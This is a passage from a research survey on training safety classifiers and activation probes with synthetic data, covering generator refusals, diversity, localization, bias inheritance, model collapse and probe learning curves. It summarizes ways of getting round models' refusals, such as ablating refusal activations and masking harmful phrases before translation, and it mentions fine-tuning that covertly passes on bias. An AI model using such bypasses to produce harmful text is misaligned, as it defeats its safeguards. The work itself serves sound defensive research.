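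Variance between training runs makes a model repetitive. If people split evenly between two answers, two people match half the time. If one run learns a 70–30 split and another learns 30–70, the runs average to the correct 50–50 split, but two answers from the same run match 58% of the time.

The last term can also have the opposite effect. Suppose people choose the first of two answers 90% of the time, but the model hasn't learned this and still chooses each answer half the time. Two people's answers match 82% of the time, while two answers from the model match only 50% of the time. The last term is negative because the model's error has moved probability away from the popular answer, and it is large enough to outweigh the squared bias. So a poorly fitted model can err in either direction, depending on where it started and what it is meant to imitate.

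Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching rates can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. So as fine-tuning brings the model closer to the human answers, its diversity must approach theirs. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 survey answers, every model was within 10% of the human rate on all three surveys. But small amounts of data could do harm, and the model that started closest to 1 rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

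This result has two limits for a developer of safety classifiers. A model with the right amount of variety can still give the wrong answers, because a 90–10 split and a 10–90 split have the same matching rate. Fine-tuning also needs real examples, which the developer lacks.

### Refused and softened examples

Safety training teaches models not to write harmful text, which makes them poor sources of harmful training examples. The effect varies widely between models. For *PersonaHate* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues sent the same 155,380 prompts to eight models, each asking for a fictional character's private views about one of 34 identity groups. Half the prompts asked for positive views and half for negative. Claude 3 Haiku gave a usable answer to 12.3% of the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.1% and Llama 3.1 8B to 99.2%.

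Models sometimes answer a prompt without producing the requested harmful text. GPT-4o-mini answered 70.5% of the prompts, but a panel of six model judges labelled only 3.6% of its answers hateful, compared with 18.7% of Llama's. Combining each model's answer rate with the share of its answers labelled hateful gives about 28,800 hateful texts from Llama and about 820 from Claude for the same prompts. A developer who counts only refusals will therefore underestimate how much harmful text is missing. *ToxiGAN* (2026) likewise reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 tended to avoid writing explicitly toxic text, or failed to write it, even with prompts designed to elicit it.

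Some guard-model developers avoid the problem by using generators without safety training. These generators produce harmful text, but it isn't always as varied as human abuse. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, altered the internal activations of several open models so that they would not refuse, then had them rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones. The generated datasets contained between 293 and 386 different insults, while a comparable human dataset contained 390.

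The larger difference was in how often each word appeared. One swear word appeared 15,413 times in the text from Qwen3 32B, whereas the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. Pletenev and colleagues treat this repetition as a general weakness of language models, but judging by their counts, it varies between models. The most common term made up 56% of all uses of the top five terms in Qwen's text, but only 41% in Llama 3 8B's, about the same as the 42% in the human data.

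Developers can also fine-tune a generator on real toxic text. *ToxiLab* (2024) found that this made the output considerably more diverse and realistic than prompting did, but that the output became repetitive in later rounds of training. The models still had trouble with sarcasm and implicit bias.

### Target groups that disappear

Having a model paraphrase a real hateful post might seem safer than having it invent one, because the real post already has a target and a label. Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, tested paraphrasing with posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. They had three open models paraphrase each post, and two expert annotators examined 1,000 paraphrases from each model.

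Over a third of the paraphrases no longer mentioned the group the original was about. References to gender, race and sexuality fell the most, while references to religion and disability fell less. The researchers suggest that safety training focuses on the most common targets of hate, so the models avoid mentioning those most. Over half of the posts that concerned more than one category, such as posts about black women, mentioned only one or none after paraphrasing.

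Nearly half the paraphrases also changed label, mostly from hateful to harmless, so a developer who copied the original labels would get many of them wrong. Some changed from harmless to hateful, when a model turned a sarcastic post defending a group into a sincere attack on it. Outright failures, such as refusals, were far less common, at 5% to 14%. Two of the three models had no official safety mechanism but also softened the posts, so deliberate safeguards can't be the only cause.

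The paraphrases also changed the wording. In the real posts, the words most typical of hate against each group were largely slurs and swear words. In the paraphrases, the most typical words included no slurs, but did include "individuals", "person" and "woman". One model rewrote a crude demand to stop as "kindly halt this conduct". This is a reality gap as well as a coverage gap, and the annotators could tell generated posts from real ones with 88% accuracy.

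Filtering out mislabeled examples can make the coverage gap worse, even when the filter works as intended. Casula and colleagues ran the paraphrases through a classifier trained on the real posts and discarded those whose predicted label differed from the original's. This reduced the share of examples labeled hateful from 26% to between 2% and 4%.

### What the prompt names

The simplest way to keep a group in the data is to name it in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked for each of their 34 groups equally often and then sampled the results for balance. The largest group in their training set has only about 1.17 times as many examples as the smallest. People also write about some groups more than others when left to choose. In HateXplain, a dataset of real posts, the three most common target groups account for 44.4% of the labelled examples and the ten rarest for 2.7%.

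In manual checks reported in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024), naming the targeted group mostly made generated posts more realistic and their labels more accurate. However, it does not guarantee more usable examples. In *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, Casula and Tonelli (2025) asked for 50,000 hateful posts in each of 24 set-ups, half of which named a target. From each, they kept up to 15,000 posts that a classifier also labelled hateful. Naming the target left fewer hateful posts in eight of the twelve pairs of set-ups, more in two and about the same number in two. In the pair with the largest drop, about 500 posts remained with the target named, compared with 15,000 without. The classifier was trained on only 1,000 real posts, so it may have rejected good examples about groups it had rarely seen.

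Personas add variety within a group. Zhang and colleagues took personas from a general collection and also had GPT-4o describe the people likely to have written hateful posts on the forum 4chan. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, personas raised the average distance in meaning between texts from 0.42 to 0.58. This increase looks better than the result for emails in *BARE*, perhaps because a speaker's beliefs shape an opinion about a group more than they shape a routine email.

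Using several generators also helped. Claude supplied 2.4% of the texts, but its texts were the nearest match for 5.8% of the range of meanings that all eight models covered together. This benefit may not be reliable, because models from four developers favoured the same choices in the lighthouse stories.

A prompt template can also create gaps. All 155,380 prompts asked for a monologue of two or three sentences. Adding personas or groups would not produce a long conversation, a reply in an argument or abuse hidden in a computer file. A developer who checks coverage only by target group would miss these gaps.

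### Translated harm and local harm

Most safety data is in English, and translation is the cheapest way to cover other languages. Developers now claim that their guard models cover as many as 119 languages, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that the models' multilingual data relies substantially on machine translation from English. Translated data covers only the harms in the English data, so it leaves out local extremist movements, regional slurs and scams on payment services that English speakers don't use, unless the English data already included them.

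*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) avoids this by using 25 specific types of harm for each country, based on local institutions, platforms and laws. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test for Southeast Asian languages, argues that local speakers must write such examples.

Even an accurate translation can change how harmful a request sounds, so a label copied from the English version may be wrong. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), native speakers found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12 of 30 translated prompts. Five of those 12 were translated perfectly but had also shifted in framing, for example by sounding less threatening or less specific.

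Refusals interfere here too, because a model may decline to translate a harmful prompt. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found a way round this:

1. A language model replaces the harmful phrases in an English prompt with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance.
2. It translates the remaining text, which is now harmless.
3. It fills the blanks in the new language, either with general terms or with local ones from a "cultural card", a generated list of groups, organizations and events that matter to speakers of that language.
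4. A judge checks that the result is still harmful and reads naturally.

Filling the same blanks with harmless terms produces hard negatives. Safety experts who spoke the languages rated the prompts 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, often because the softened prompt still read as harmful.

The effect of the missing local content is less clear. Neuwinger and colleagues tested translated and localized prompts on eight open chat models, using two sets of source prompts. In 14 of the 16 comparisons, the localized prompts drew harmful answers less often on average. With one set, Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers to 5.3% of translated prompts and 2.6% of localized ones. But they also report failures that only the localized prompts exposed, which an average would hide.

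Results for guard models also differ. In *CultureGuard* (2025), training on culturally adapted data instead of plain translations raised a guard model's average score only slightly, from 81.69 to 82.78. But *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Abdullahi and colleagues in which the F1 of English-centred guard models dropped sharply on prompts fully localized to African languages. Localization may matter most where a language and its local harms are rare in the training data.

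### Gaps that a better prompt can fix

A developer can often find the cause of a gap by asking the generator for the missing kind of example by name. If it then writes good examples, the original prompt caused the gap. This is probably why the newsgroups were missing, since the base model could already write for them. Zhang and colleagues also extended their data to hostility over vaccines, masks and the Capitol riot by substituting those topics for the identity group. If the generator refuses or writes something mild, the developer needs a different generator or a method like the labelled blanks.

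Sometimes the generator complies and writes fluently but gets the content wrong, because its training data contained few or no real examples. Asking again or sampling more widely only produces more guesses. The developer can add the missing knowledge to the prompt, such as a description of a new product or a list of current slurs from people who encounter them, but somebody has to supply it.

These gaps are hard to detect from the generated text alone. In Neuwinger and colleagues' method, one language model wrote the cultural cards and another verified them. The experts could judge whether a prompt about a local group was convincing, but they would never have seen a prompt about a group that neither model had listed.

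## Whether a trained classifier inherits the generator's gaps

A classifier trained on generated text may inherit the generator's blind spots, but direct tests support this only under some conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that generators over-represent the most common patterns in their own training data, so a student model trained on their output can end up with an exaggerated form of the teacher's social biases.

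### A test with a known blind spot

*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) uses natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral). Models trained for this task have a well-known tendency to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" contains every word of "The actor paid the doctor" but doesn't imply it.

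The habit usually gives the right answer on MultiNLI, a general collection of about 392,000 training examples. It often fails on HANS, a test set that Pavlick and two other researchers had built earlier to catch this shortcut and two related ones. Zhang and Pavlick therefore measured general accuracy on MultiNLI and the blind spot on HANS. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a classifier on 0, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 100,000 or 391,722 MultiNLI examples, which gave six starting points.
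2. They fine-tuned a second copy of Llama-2-7B on MultiNLI to write new examples with a requested label, and generated about 1.8 million.
3. They trained each classifier further on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 examples of one type. These were original MultiNLI examples, a random sample of the synthetic ones, or a deliberately biased synthetic set in which every entailment example had complete word overlap and no other example did.

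The random synthetic data was expected to raise accuracy on MultiNLI and lower it on HANS, but it clearly did both only for the classifier that started from 20,000 examples. The classifier already trained on all of MultiNLI also lost a fair amount of accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data. In most settings, the original data raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than the synthetic data did. On MultiNLI, enough synthetic data helped the less-trained classifiers about as much as original data did.

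The deliberately biased data had a much larger effect. Accuracy fell towards zero on the HANS cases with complete word overlap and no entailment. This shows that the classifier could learn from generated examples to treat word overlap as entailment, and that the test could detect this, so the weak effect of ordinary synthetic data needs another explanation.

Zhang and Pavlick's counts of examples with complete overlap suggest one:

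| Label | Original data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.64% | 3.85% |
| Neutral | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| Contradiction | 0.13% | 0.24% |

Overlap was about twice as common in the synthetic data as in the original data for all three labels. If the labels are equally frequent, an example with complete overlap is an entailment 90% of the time in the original data and 91% in the synthetic data, so the misleading cue was hardly more reliable in the synthetic data. A synthetic training set of 73,080 examples would contain about 89 counterexamples to the shortcut, compared with about 45 in an original set of the same size and none in the biased set.

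### What the null result means for safety classifiers

The experiment shows that a generator doesn't always exaggerate a misleading cue. It provides little evidence about coverage gaps, because the random synthetic data still contained the examples that contradict the cue. A generator that refuses to write a kind of harmful request supplies no such examples, so the deliberately biased set is the closer comparison.

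The generator had also learned from hundreds of thousands of real examples of the task, which developers of safety classifiers rarely have. Zhang and Pavlick suggest that unfiltered synthetic data would probably not cause significant problems of this type. However, they tested only one cue in one task with one fairly small model, and they caution that other biases may behave differently.

Generated data can even shrink this blind spot. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) picked out the MultiNLI examples on which a classifier's confidence fluctuated most during training. They gave GPT-3 five similar examples at a time, asked for new ones with the same pattern, and kept the half that looked hardest for the classifier. Crowdworkers then labelled the examples that were kept. A classifier trained on 102,885 of these examples scored 89.3% on HANS, compared with 78.1% for one trained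 on MultiNLI, which is about four times as large.

People contributed a great deal to this result. Liu and colleagues prompted for the three labels equally often, but crowdworkers marked only 15% of the examples as contradictions, so labels copied from the prompts would often have been wrong. They could not afford to test each step separately, so the gain may come from the choice of difficult patterns, the human labels or both. The new data also had its own misleading cues. Words such as "second" and "was" correlated with particular labels for no obvious reason.

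### More variety and more sources

If inheritance depends on what the generated data contains, more varied data should reduce it. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated training sets at seven levels of diversity for two tasks, answering questions about long documents and completing short stories. They made the questions less diverse by replacing some with paraphrases of others, and varied the diversity of the stories by changing the number of topics in the prompts. They then trained models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and measured their loss on real test data. A lower loss means the model predicts that text better.

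More diverse training data generally lowered the loss. But models trained on generated data always did worse than models trained on real data, even in the story task, where the most varied generated sets were more diverse than the real one. Zhu, Lin and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and generated data was 2.5 to 3.0 for stories, but only about 0.01 for questions. For stories, the divergence mostly grew with diversity while the loss fell, so the added variety seems to have helped more than the added distance from real stories hurt.

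Such a shift may affect a classifier less than it affected these models. The models' loss rises whenever real answers differ from generated ones in length or wording, but a classifier can ignore differences that don't affect the label.

Using several generators is another way to add variety. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, started from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions with human-written responses. They had a Llama model write new responses to all the instructions, then divided the same instructions among four models from different developers to make a second version. They fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each synthetic version and on the human responses.

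Models trained on several sources predicted unseen human text better than models trained on one. Their output was also less uniform, as measured by perplexity, which is 1 for text that a model predicts perfectly and higher for text it predicts less well. The output's average perplexity, measured with the original 8-billion-parameter model, was 1.26 after training on one source, 1.38 after several and 2.68 after human data. Using several sources therefore closed less than a tenth of the gap between one source and human data.

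Schaffelder and Gatt also tested the fine-tuned models as judges. Each model chose between pairs of news summaries, and its score measures how much it favoured summaries by the original Llama over those by other writers. A score of 0 means no preference.

| Fine-tuning data | 8B judge, small sources | 70B judge, medium-sized sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| One source | 0.193 | 0.179 |
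| Several sources | 0.159 | 0.126 |
| Human | −0.013 | 0.060 |

Before fine-tuning, the larger judge also preferred model-written summaries to human-written ones, with a score of 0.620. Fine-tuning on data from medium-sized or large source models barely changed this score, which stayed between 0.608 and 0.613. Fine-tuning on data from several small models lowered it to 0.488, about as far as human data did (0.498).

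The comparison changes more than the number of sources. In the single-source condition, a Llama model learned from Llama text, while the other condition added three unrelated models with different styles and safety training. Using several sources also had a drawback when the source models were larger, because the 70-billion-parameter model then gave more answers that were both harmful and well written to prompts designed to get round its safeguards.

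### Why a classifier can exceed its generator

Most current safety classifiers start from a pretrained language model, which was trained on many kinds of text that the generator seldom produces. Generated examples train it to draw a particular distinction, which it may then apply to kinds of text that the examples omit.

Simpler classifiers have no pretraining, so they learn only from their training data. *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) covers logistic regression, which learns one weight for each input feature. The classifiers tended to treat groups less equally when the synthetic records contained a smaller share of a minority group than the real ones. This was less likely when the share stayed the same.

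Recognizing an example is also often easier than producing one. To write a convincing threat, a generator has to get the vocabulary, tone and circumstances right, while a classifier needs only enough evidence to label the message correctly. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a result from statistical learning theory that a boundary between classes is generally easier to learn than the full distribution of examples. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies reward models that compute their scores from a language model's own probabilities. It proves that such a model can learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones while its probability of producing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor.

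A model can generate a good answer without ranking it highest. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, a task in which every answer can be checked. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it kept 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, likewise found large disagreements between the answers language models generate and the scores they give those answers. A developer who uses one model as both generator and judge can't assume it will catch its own mistakes.

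### Why it may not

A classifier's prior knowledge helps only if using it reduces error on the training data. Suppose that 99% of generated harmful requests contain an explicit term and no generated harmless request does. A classifier that looks only for the term gets 99.5% of a balanced generated dataset right, so training has almost no error left to correct. If only 40% of real harmful requests contain the term, the same classifier catches only 40% of them, even though it may have the knowledge to recognize the rest.

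Detecting a kind of harmful input that is missing from the training data may also require a different cue. A classifier trained on direct requests for a weapon can often recognize the same request inside a story, because the dangerous content is still there. In a slow multi-turn conversation, each message may be harmless on its own, and the harm may appear only when they are combined. Training on single messages doesn't reward combining them, just as training on bare tables didn't teach Tobin and colleagues' networks to ignore other objects.

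Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, found that a model fine-tuned partly on its own biased answers improved on some classification tasks but inherited the bias on others. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer opinion questions with prompts that introduced cultural bias, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of these answers and real survey responses. When generated answers made up 10% or 20% of the mixture, the model's F1 generally rose on tasks such as hate speech detection. On detecting misogyny and homophobia, F1 fell even at small shares, and fell further as the share grew. The researchers attribute this decline to the biased data reinforcing the stereotypes that a model must notice to do these tasks.

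The same team tested gender bias by having the model infer people's professions from their biographies. Adding generated biographies raised accuracy for men and lowered it for women, a pattern that average accuracy could hide. But the direction of inherited bias is hard to predict. In a larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini, biased data shifted hiring and salary recommendations towards women. Li and colleagues suspect that the model's earlier fairness training caused the reversal.

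Reading the examples can't rule out inheritance either. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on innocent-looking stories and code can pass on a chosen social bias without lowering scores on standard benchmarks.

### Losing rare cases over repeated rounds

Developers sometimes use one batch of generated examples as seeds for the next, or fine-tune the generator on its own output. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse, and it usually affects rare cases early.

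Chance alone is enough to remove rare kinds of examples. A generator might learn each kind's share from the previous round's examples and reproduce it exactly on average. If a kind has a share of 0.5% and each round has 500 examples, the probability that a round contains none is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%, and the kind can't return after that. Over enough rounds, only one kind remains. Because a kind's expected share never changes, a kind that starts at 5% has only a 5% chance of being the one that remains. A generator that favours common kinds would lose rare ones sooner.

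Keeping the real data prevents this complete loss. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out two cases for a generator that fits a normal distribution to n examples per round. If each round's output replaces the earlier data, the variance shrinks to zero. If the generator trains on all the real and synthetic data so far, the expected variance settles at this fraction of the original:

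α = sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

With 100 examples per round, α is about 98%. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) finds the same contrast in test error, which keeps growing when synthetic data replaces real data but levels off when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that collapse generally persists in mixtures unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This seems to contradict *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, but the two papers make different comparisons. *Strong Model Collapse* holds the total number of examples fixed and compares a mixture with purely real data, so it measures what a developer loses by replacing real examples. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* tests whether the error grows without limit over many rounds, which a mixture can avoid while still performing worse than the same amount of real data.

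In experiments by Zhu, Lin and colleagues, the effect of generated data depended partly on whether it replaced real data or was added to it. Replacing even 10% of the real data while keeping the total fixed raised the loss. Adding generated questions to about 2,200 real ones lowered it, although the 1-billion-parameter model began to get worse once generated data made up about 80% of the total. Adding generated stories to 2,000 real ones gradually made the models worse, probably because the generated stories were so unlike the real ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) similarly concludes that the safe share of synthetic data depends on the task.

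Adding fresh real data in every round doesn't always protect minority groups. In each round, Li and colleagues mixed 3,600 real biographies with an equal number of generated ones, and accuracy still declined for both men and women. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which also uses biographies, repeated training widened the differences between demographic groups even while the model's perplexity improved, so the usual signs of collapse would have appeared too late to serve as a warning.

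Even counting the generated examples in each category can fail to reveal the loss of typical ones. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained an image generator on a mixture of real pictures of clothing and its own output, some of it altered with random noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had made the generated bags less typical and pushed generated images of other items into the bag category. Counts of generated examples by type of harm could be misleading in the same way if the examples keep their label but become less typical.

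### What verification can prevent

Discarding bad examples before training can also prevent collapse, even when the verifier makes mistakes. Feng and colleagues worked out how accurate it has to be for a linear classifier with unlimited data. Suppose the generator gives a fraction p of examples the wrong label, and the verifier keeps a fraction φ of the correctly labelled examples and ψ of the wrongly labelled ones. Training finds the right boundary if more correct than incorrect labels survive:

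(1 − p) · φ > p · ψ, or equivalently p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Without a verifier, all labels are kept (φ and ψ are both 1), and the generator can mislabel almost half the examples before the classifier fails. If a verifier keeps 90% of correct labels (φ = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (ψ = 0.3), the limit rises to 75%. Above the limit, the classifier learns the opposite of the correct labels.

In this model, the inputs come from the real distribution and only the labels are generated, so the result applies to wrong labels and not to coverage gaps. Removing examples can't add a kind of input that is missing from the data. The average error rate can also be low while the rate for one kind of input is high. If a generator mislabels 10% of all posts but 80% of sarcastic ones, the same verifier would leave more wrong labels than right ones among the sarcastic posts.

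In Feng and colleagues' experiments with eigenvalues and news summaries, models trained on a generator's unfiltered output did worse than the generator, but models trained on imperfectly filtered output could do better. When Llama 2 wrote the summaries, filtering them with Llama 3, a stronger model, gave worse results than filtering them with Llama 2 itself.

Over many rounds, the model takes on the verifier's limits. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear regression that an outside verifier can bring early improvements, but that the model eventually converges to the verifier's knowledge. Qiao and colleagues showed that a filter that always favours examples near one target drives the variance to zero, even when all the earlier data is kept.

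Filtering synthetic images against a small, unrepresentative set of real images can preserve less variety than selecting them at random. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, random selection covered more of the variety in real images after ten rounds than any of three standard filters. On a scale from 0 to 1, random selection scored 0.48 and the filters scored between 0.35 and 0.47. The same filters did no worse than random selection on this measure in two other image collections, one of them made up of faces, so a partial reference is not always harmful. On CIFAR-10, a filter that combined the references of ten separate data holders scored 0.58.

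## More kinds of example or more of each kind

A developer with a fixed budget for generated examples has to divide it between breadth (more kinds) and depth (more of each kind). The usual advice is to favour breadth, and the robotics experiments with textures support that advice. For activation probes, breadth matters much more for some concepts than for others.

### The case for breadth

Part of the advice comes from *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions, was right 82% of the time on new questions from that set, but 54% of the time on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Probes trained on 41 datasets covering 14 types of task were right about 70% of the time on the same eight datasets, even though the training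 data included none of their task types.

The researchers then separately varied the number of task types and the number of examples per dataset. Accuracy generally rose as they added task types, but ten examples from each dataset (about 400 in total) worked about as well as 800 from each (up to 33,000 in total). The benefit of adding task types also depended on the classifier. Fine-tuning the whole language model worked worse than training a probe when there was one task type, but much better when there were many.

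*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result for a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When trained on 500 randomly chosen examples, the model performed within 3% of how it did when trained on the full set. A random sample keeps the common kinds of example in roughly their original proportions, so the experiment mostly reduced the number of examples of each kind, although the paper presents it as a test of diversity.

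### Learning curves for three concepts

Checkervarty tested whether the advice holds equally for different concepts. The probes had to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, or replies that follow the user's instruction. They took their input from one layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

The 14 test sets contain 6,462 conversations. Four sets cover high-stakes situations, four cover harmful replies and six cover instruction-following. The high-stakes sets come from McKenzie and colleagues and consist of chatbot conversations, medical transcriptions, doctor–patient dialogues and logs of an assistant using software tools. Each instruction-following set is built around a different failure, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a supplied document or answering the previous question again. Most of the harmful-reply and instruction-following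 sets pair the same user message with a good and a bad reply, so a probe that recognizes only the topic scores 0.5.

These sets include some text that humans didn't write. McKenzie and colleagues list the tool-use set as synthetic, and some replies elsewhere are templates or rewrites by a language model. Checkervarty calls training examples "real" if they come from the same sources as the test sets. The same type of probe reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for all three concepts when trained on the test distribution itself, so lower scores reflect the training data rather than a limit of the probe.

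Four language models generated the training conversations, 600 per concept for each of two prompts. The general prompt gave a definition of the concept and one example. The detailed prompt added a description of one kind of conversation for each test set and asked for one kind at a time. Checkervarty wrote these descriptions knowing how the test sets were built, and a developer may not know the deployment distribution that well. The probes then trained on random samples of 10 to 590 conversations, with eight samples of each size. The averages over the four generators were:

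| Concept | General prompt, 590 examples | Detailed prompt, 10 examples | Detailed prompt, 80 examples | Detailed prompt, 590 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmful | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Instruction-following | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

For instruction-following, a probe trained on 80 examples from the detailed prompt did as well as one trained on 590 from the general prompt. Adding examples from the general prompt could make the probe worse. With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at 80 examples to 0.71 at 590.

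To compare the speed of learning, Checkervarty fitted each learning curve with this formula:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

A(n) is the AUROC after n examples, L is the starting score, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets how steep the curve is. The fraction equals ½ when n = m, so the half-gain size m is the number of examples the probe needs to make half of its total gain.

The median half-gain size (m) was 22 examples for both high-stakes and harmful, and 164 for instruction-following. If k is 1, 80 examples give 78% of the total gain when m is 22 but 33% when m is 164.

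The concept and the test set together explained 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size. The generator, the model that the probe read and the level of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10%. But within instruction-following alone, the choice of generator mattered about as much as the test set. McKenzie and colleagues found that their simplest probe, which averages over tokens, did best with small training sets, and that more flexible probes needed more data to overtake it.

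### When one kind can stand in for another

Instruction-following might need more data because it has six kinds of conversation instead of four, or because each kind is harder to learn. To test both explanations, Checkervarty divided the training data by kind and compared three probes on each test set: one trained only on the matching kind, one on a mixture of all kinds, and one on that mixture with the matching kind removed.

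R is the half-gain size for the mixture divided by the half-gain size for the matching kind alone. If a mixture contains six equally common kinds and only one is useful for a given test, a developer needs six times as many examples from the mixture, so R is 6. If every kind is equally useful, R is 1. A third measure, T, is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others.

| Concept | Training examples | Half-gain size, matching kind | Half-gain size, mixture | R | Share of gain kept without matching kind | T |
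|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 95% | 0.98 |
| High-stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Harmful | Generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Harmful | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 76% | 0.75 |
| Instruction-following | Generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 67% | 0.80 |
| Instruction-following | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 51% | 0.59 |

These are medians, so dividing one column by another does not give R exactly. Learning a single kind halfway takes roughly 7 to 17 examples for all three concepts. The concepts differ mainly in how much examples of other kinds help. With generated data, the mixture's half-gain size was about ten times as large for instruction-following as for the other two concepts, but the matching kind's was only about 1.6 times as large. On a logarithmic scale, poor transfer between kinds accounts for 79% of the difference in the mixture's half-gain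 size with generated data, and 66% with real examples.

Training on one kind of example can substitute for training on another even when the two look different. A probe trained only on generated medical transcriptions scored 0.99 on the other three high-stakes kinds, although medical transcriptions and logs of software calls have little in common as text. Perhaps the model that the probe reads already represents danger in much the same way across these situations. By contrast, refusals, contradictions and repeated answers are all failures to follow an instruction, but detecting each may require a different comparison between the request and the reply.

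A probe can transfer well on average and still have a blind spot. One harmful kind consists of dangerous requests that the assistant either refuses or carries out. When this kind was removed from the generated data, the probe lost about two-thirds of its gain on it, although the median loss for harmful replies was only 10%. Transfer can also work in only one direction. A probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusals was close to chance on every other instruction-following kind, but a probe trained on those other kinds kept 85% of the gain on unjustified refusals.

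### Estimating the need in advance

A developer can measure T before seeing any real traffic, by listing the kinds of conversation a concept covers, generating examples of each, and testing a probe trained on one kind against the rest. Checkervarty turns T into an estimate of R:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

Here K is the number of kinds. The formula is a straight line between perfect transfer (T = 1, R = 1) and no transfer (T = 0.5, R = K).

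For high-stakes, K is 4 and T is 0.98 on generated examples, so R = 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.02 = 1.12, compared with a measured median of 1.3 over test sets. For instruction-following, K is 6 and T is 0.80, so R = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3.0, but the measured median is 6.3. A developer who relied on the formula for instruction-following would generate about half as many examples as needed.

This is probably because generated kinds resemble one another more than real kinds do. The instruction-following probes that scored 0.80 on other generated kinds scored only 0.66 on the corresponding test sets. With real examples for both training and testing, T is 0.59 and the formula gives 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. But a developer with enough real examples to measure T that way needs the estimate less.

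Using T from the test sets would not improve every estimate. It would raise the instruction-following estimate to 4.4, but it would also raise the high-stakes estimate to 2.2, further from the measured 1.3.

The formula came within a factor of two of the measured R for 12 of 14 test sets with real examples and 8 of 13 with generated ones. It ranks the three concepts correctly, but within a concept, T does not predict which kinds need the most data, so a developer cannot use it to identify where a blind spot is likely.

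### A level that more examples do not raise

The half-gain size measures how quickly a probe approaches its limit, not how high the limit is. Probes trained on real examples of the matching kind approached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Probes trained on generated examples of the matching kind had median limits of 0.84 for instruction-following, 0.95 for high-stakes and 0.96 for harmful. Checkervarty attributes the gap to how the generators write these conversations and concludes that more examples of the same kind do not close it. The curves resemble the robotics formula in which a constant error remains however much data the developer adds.

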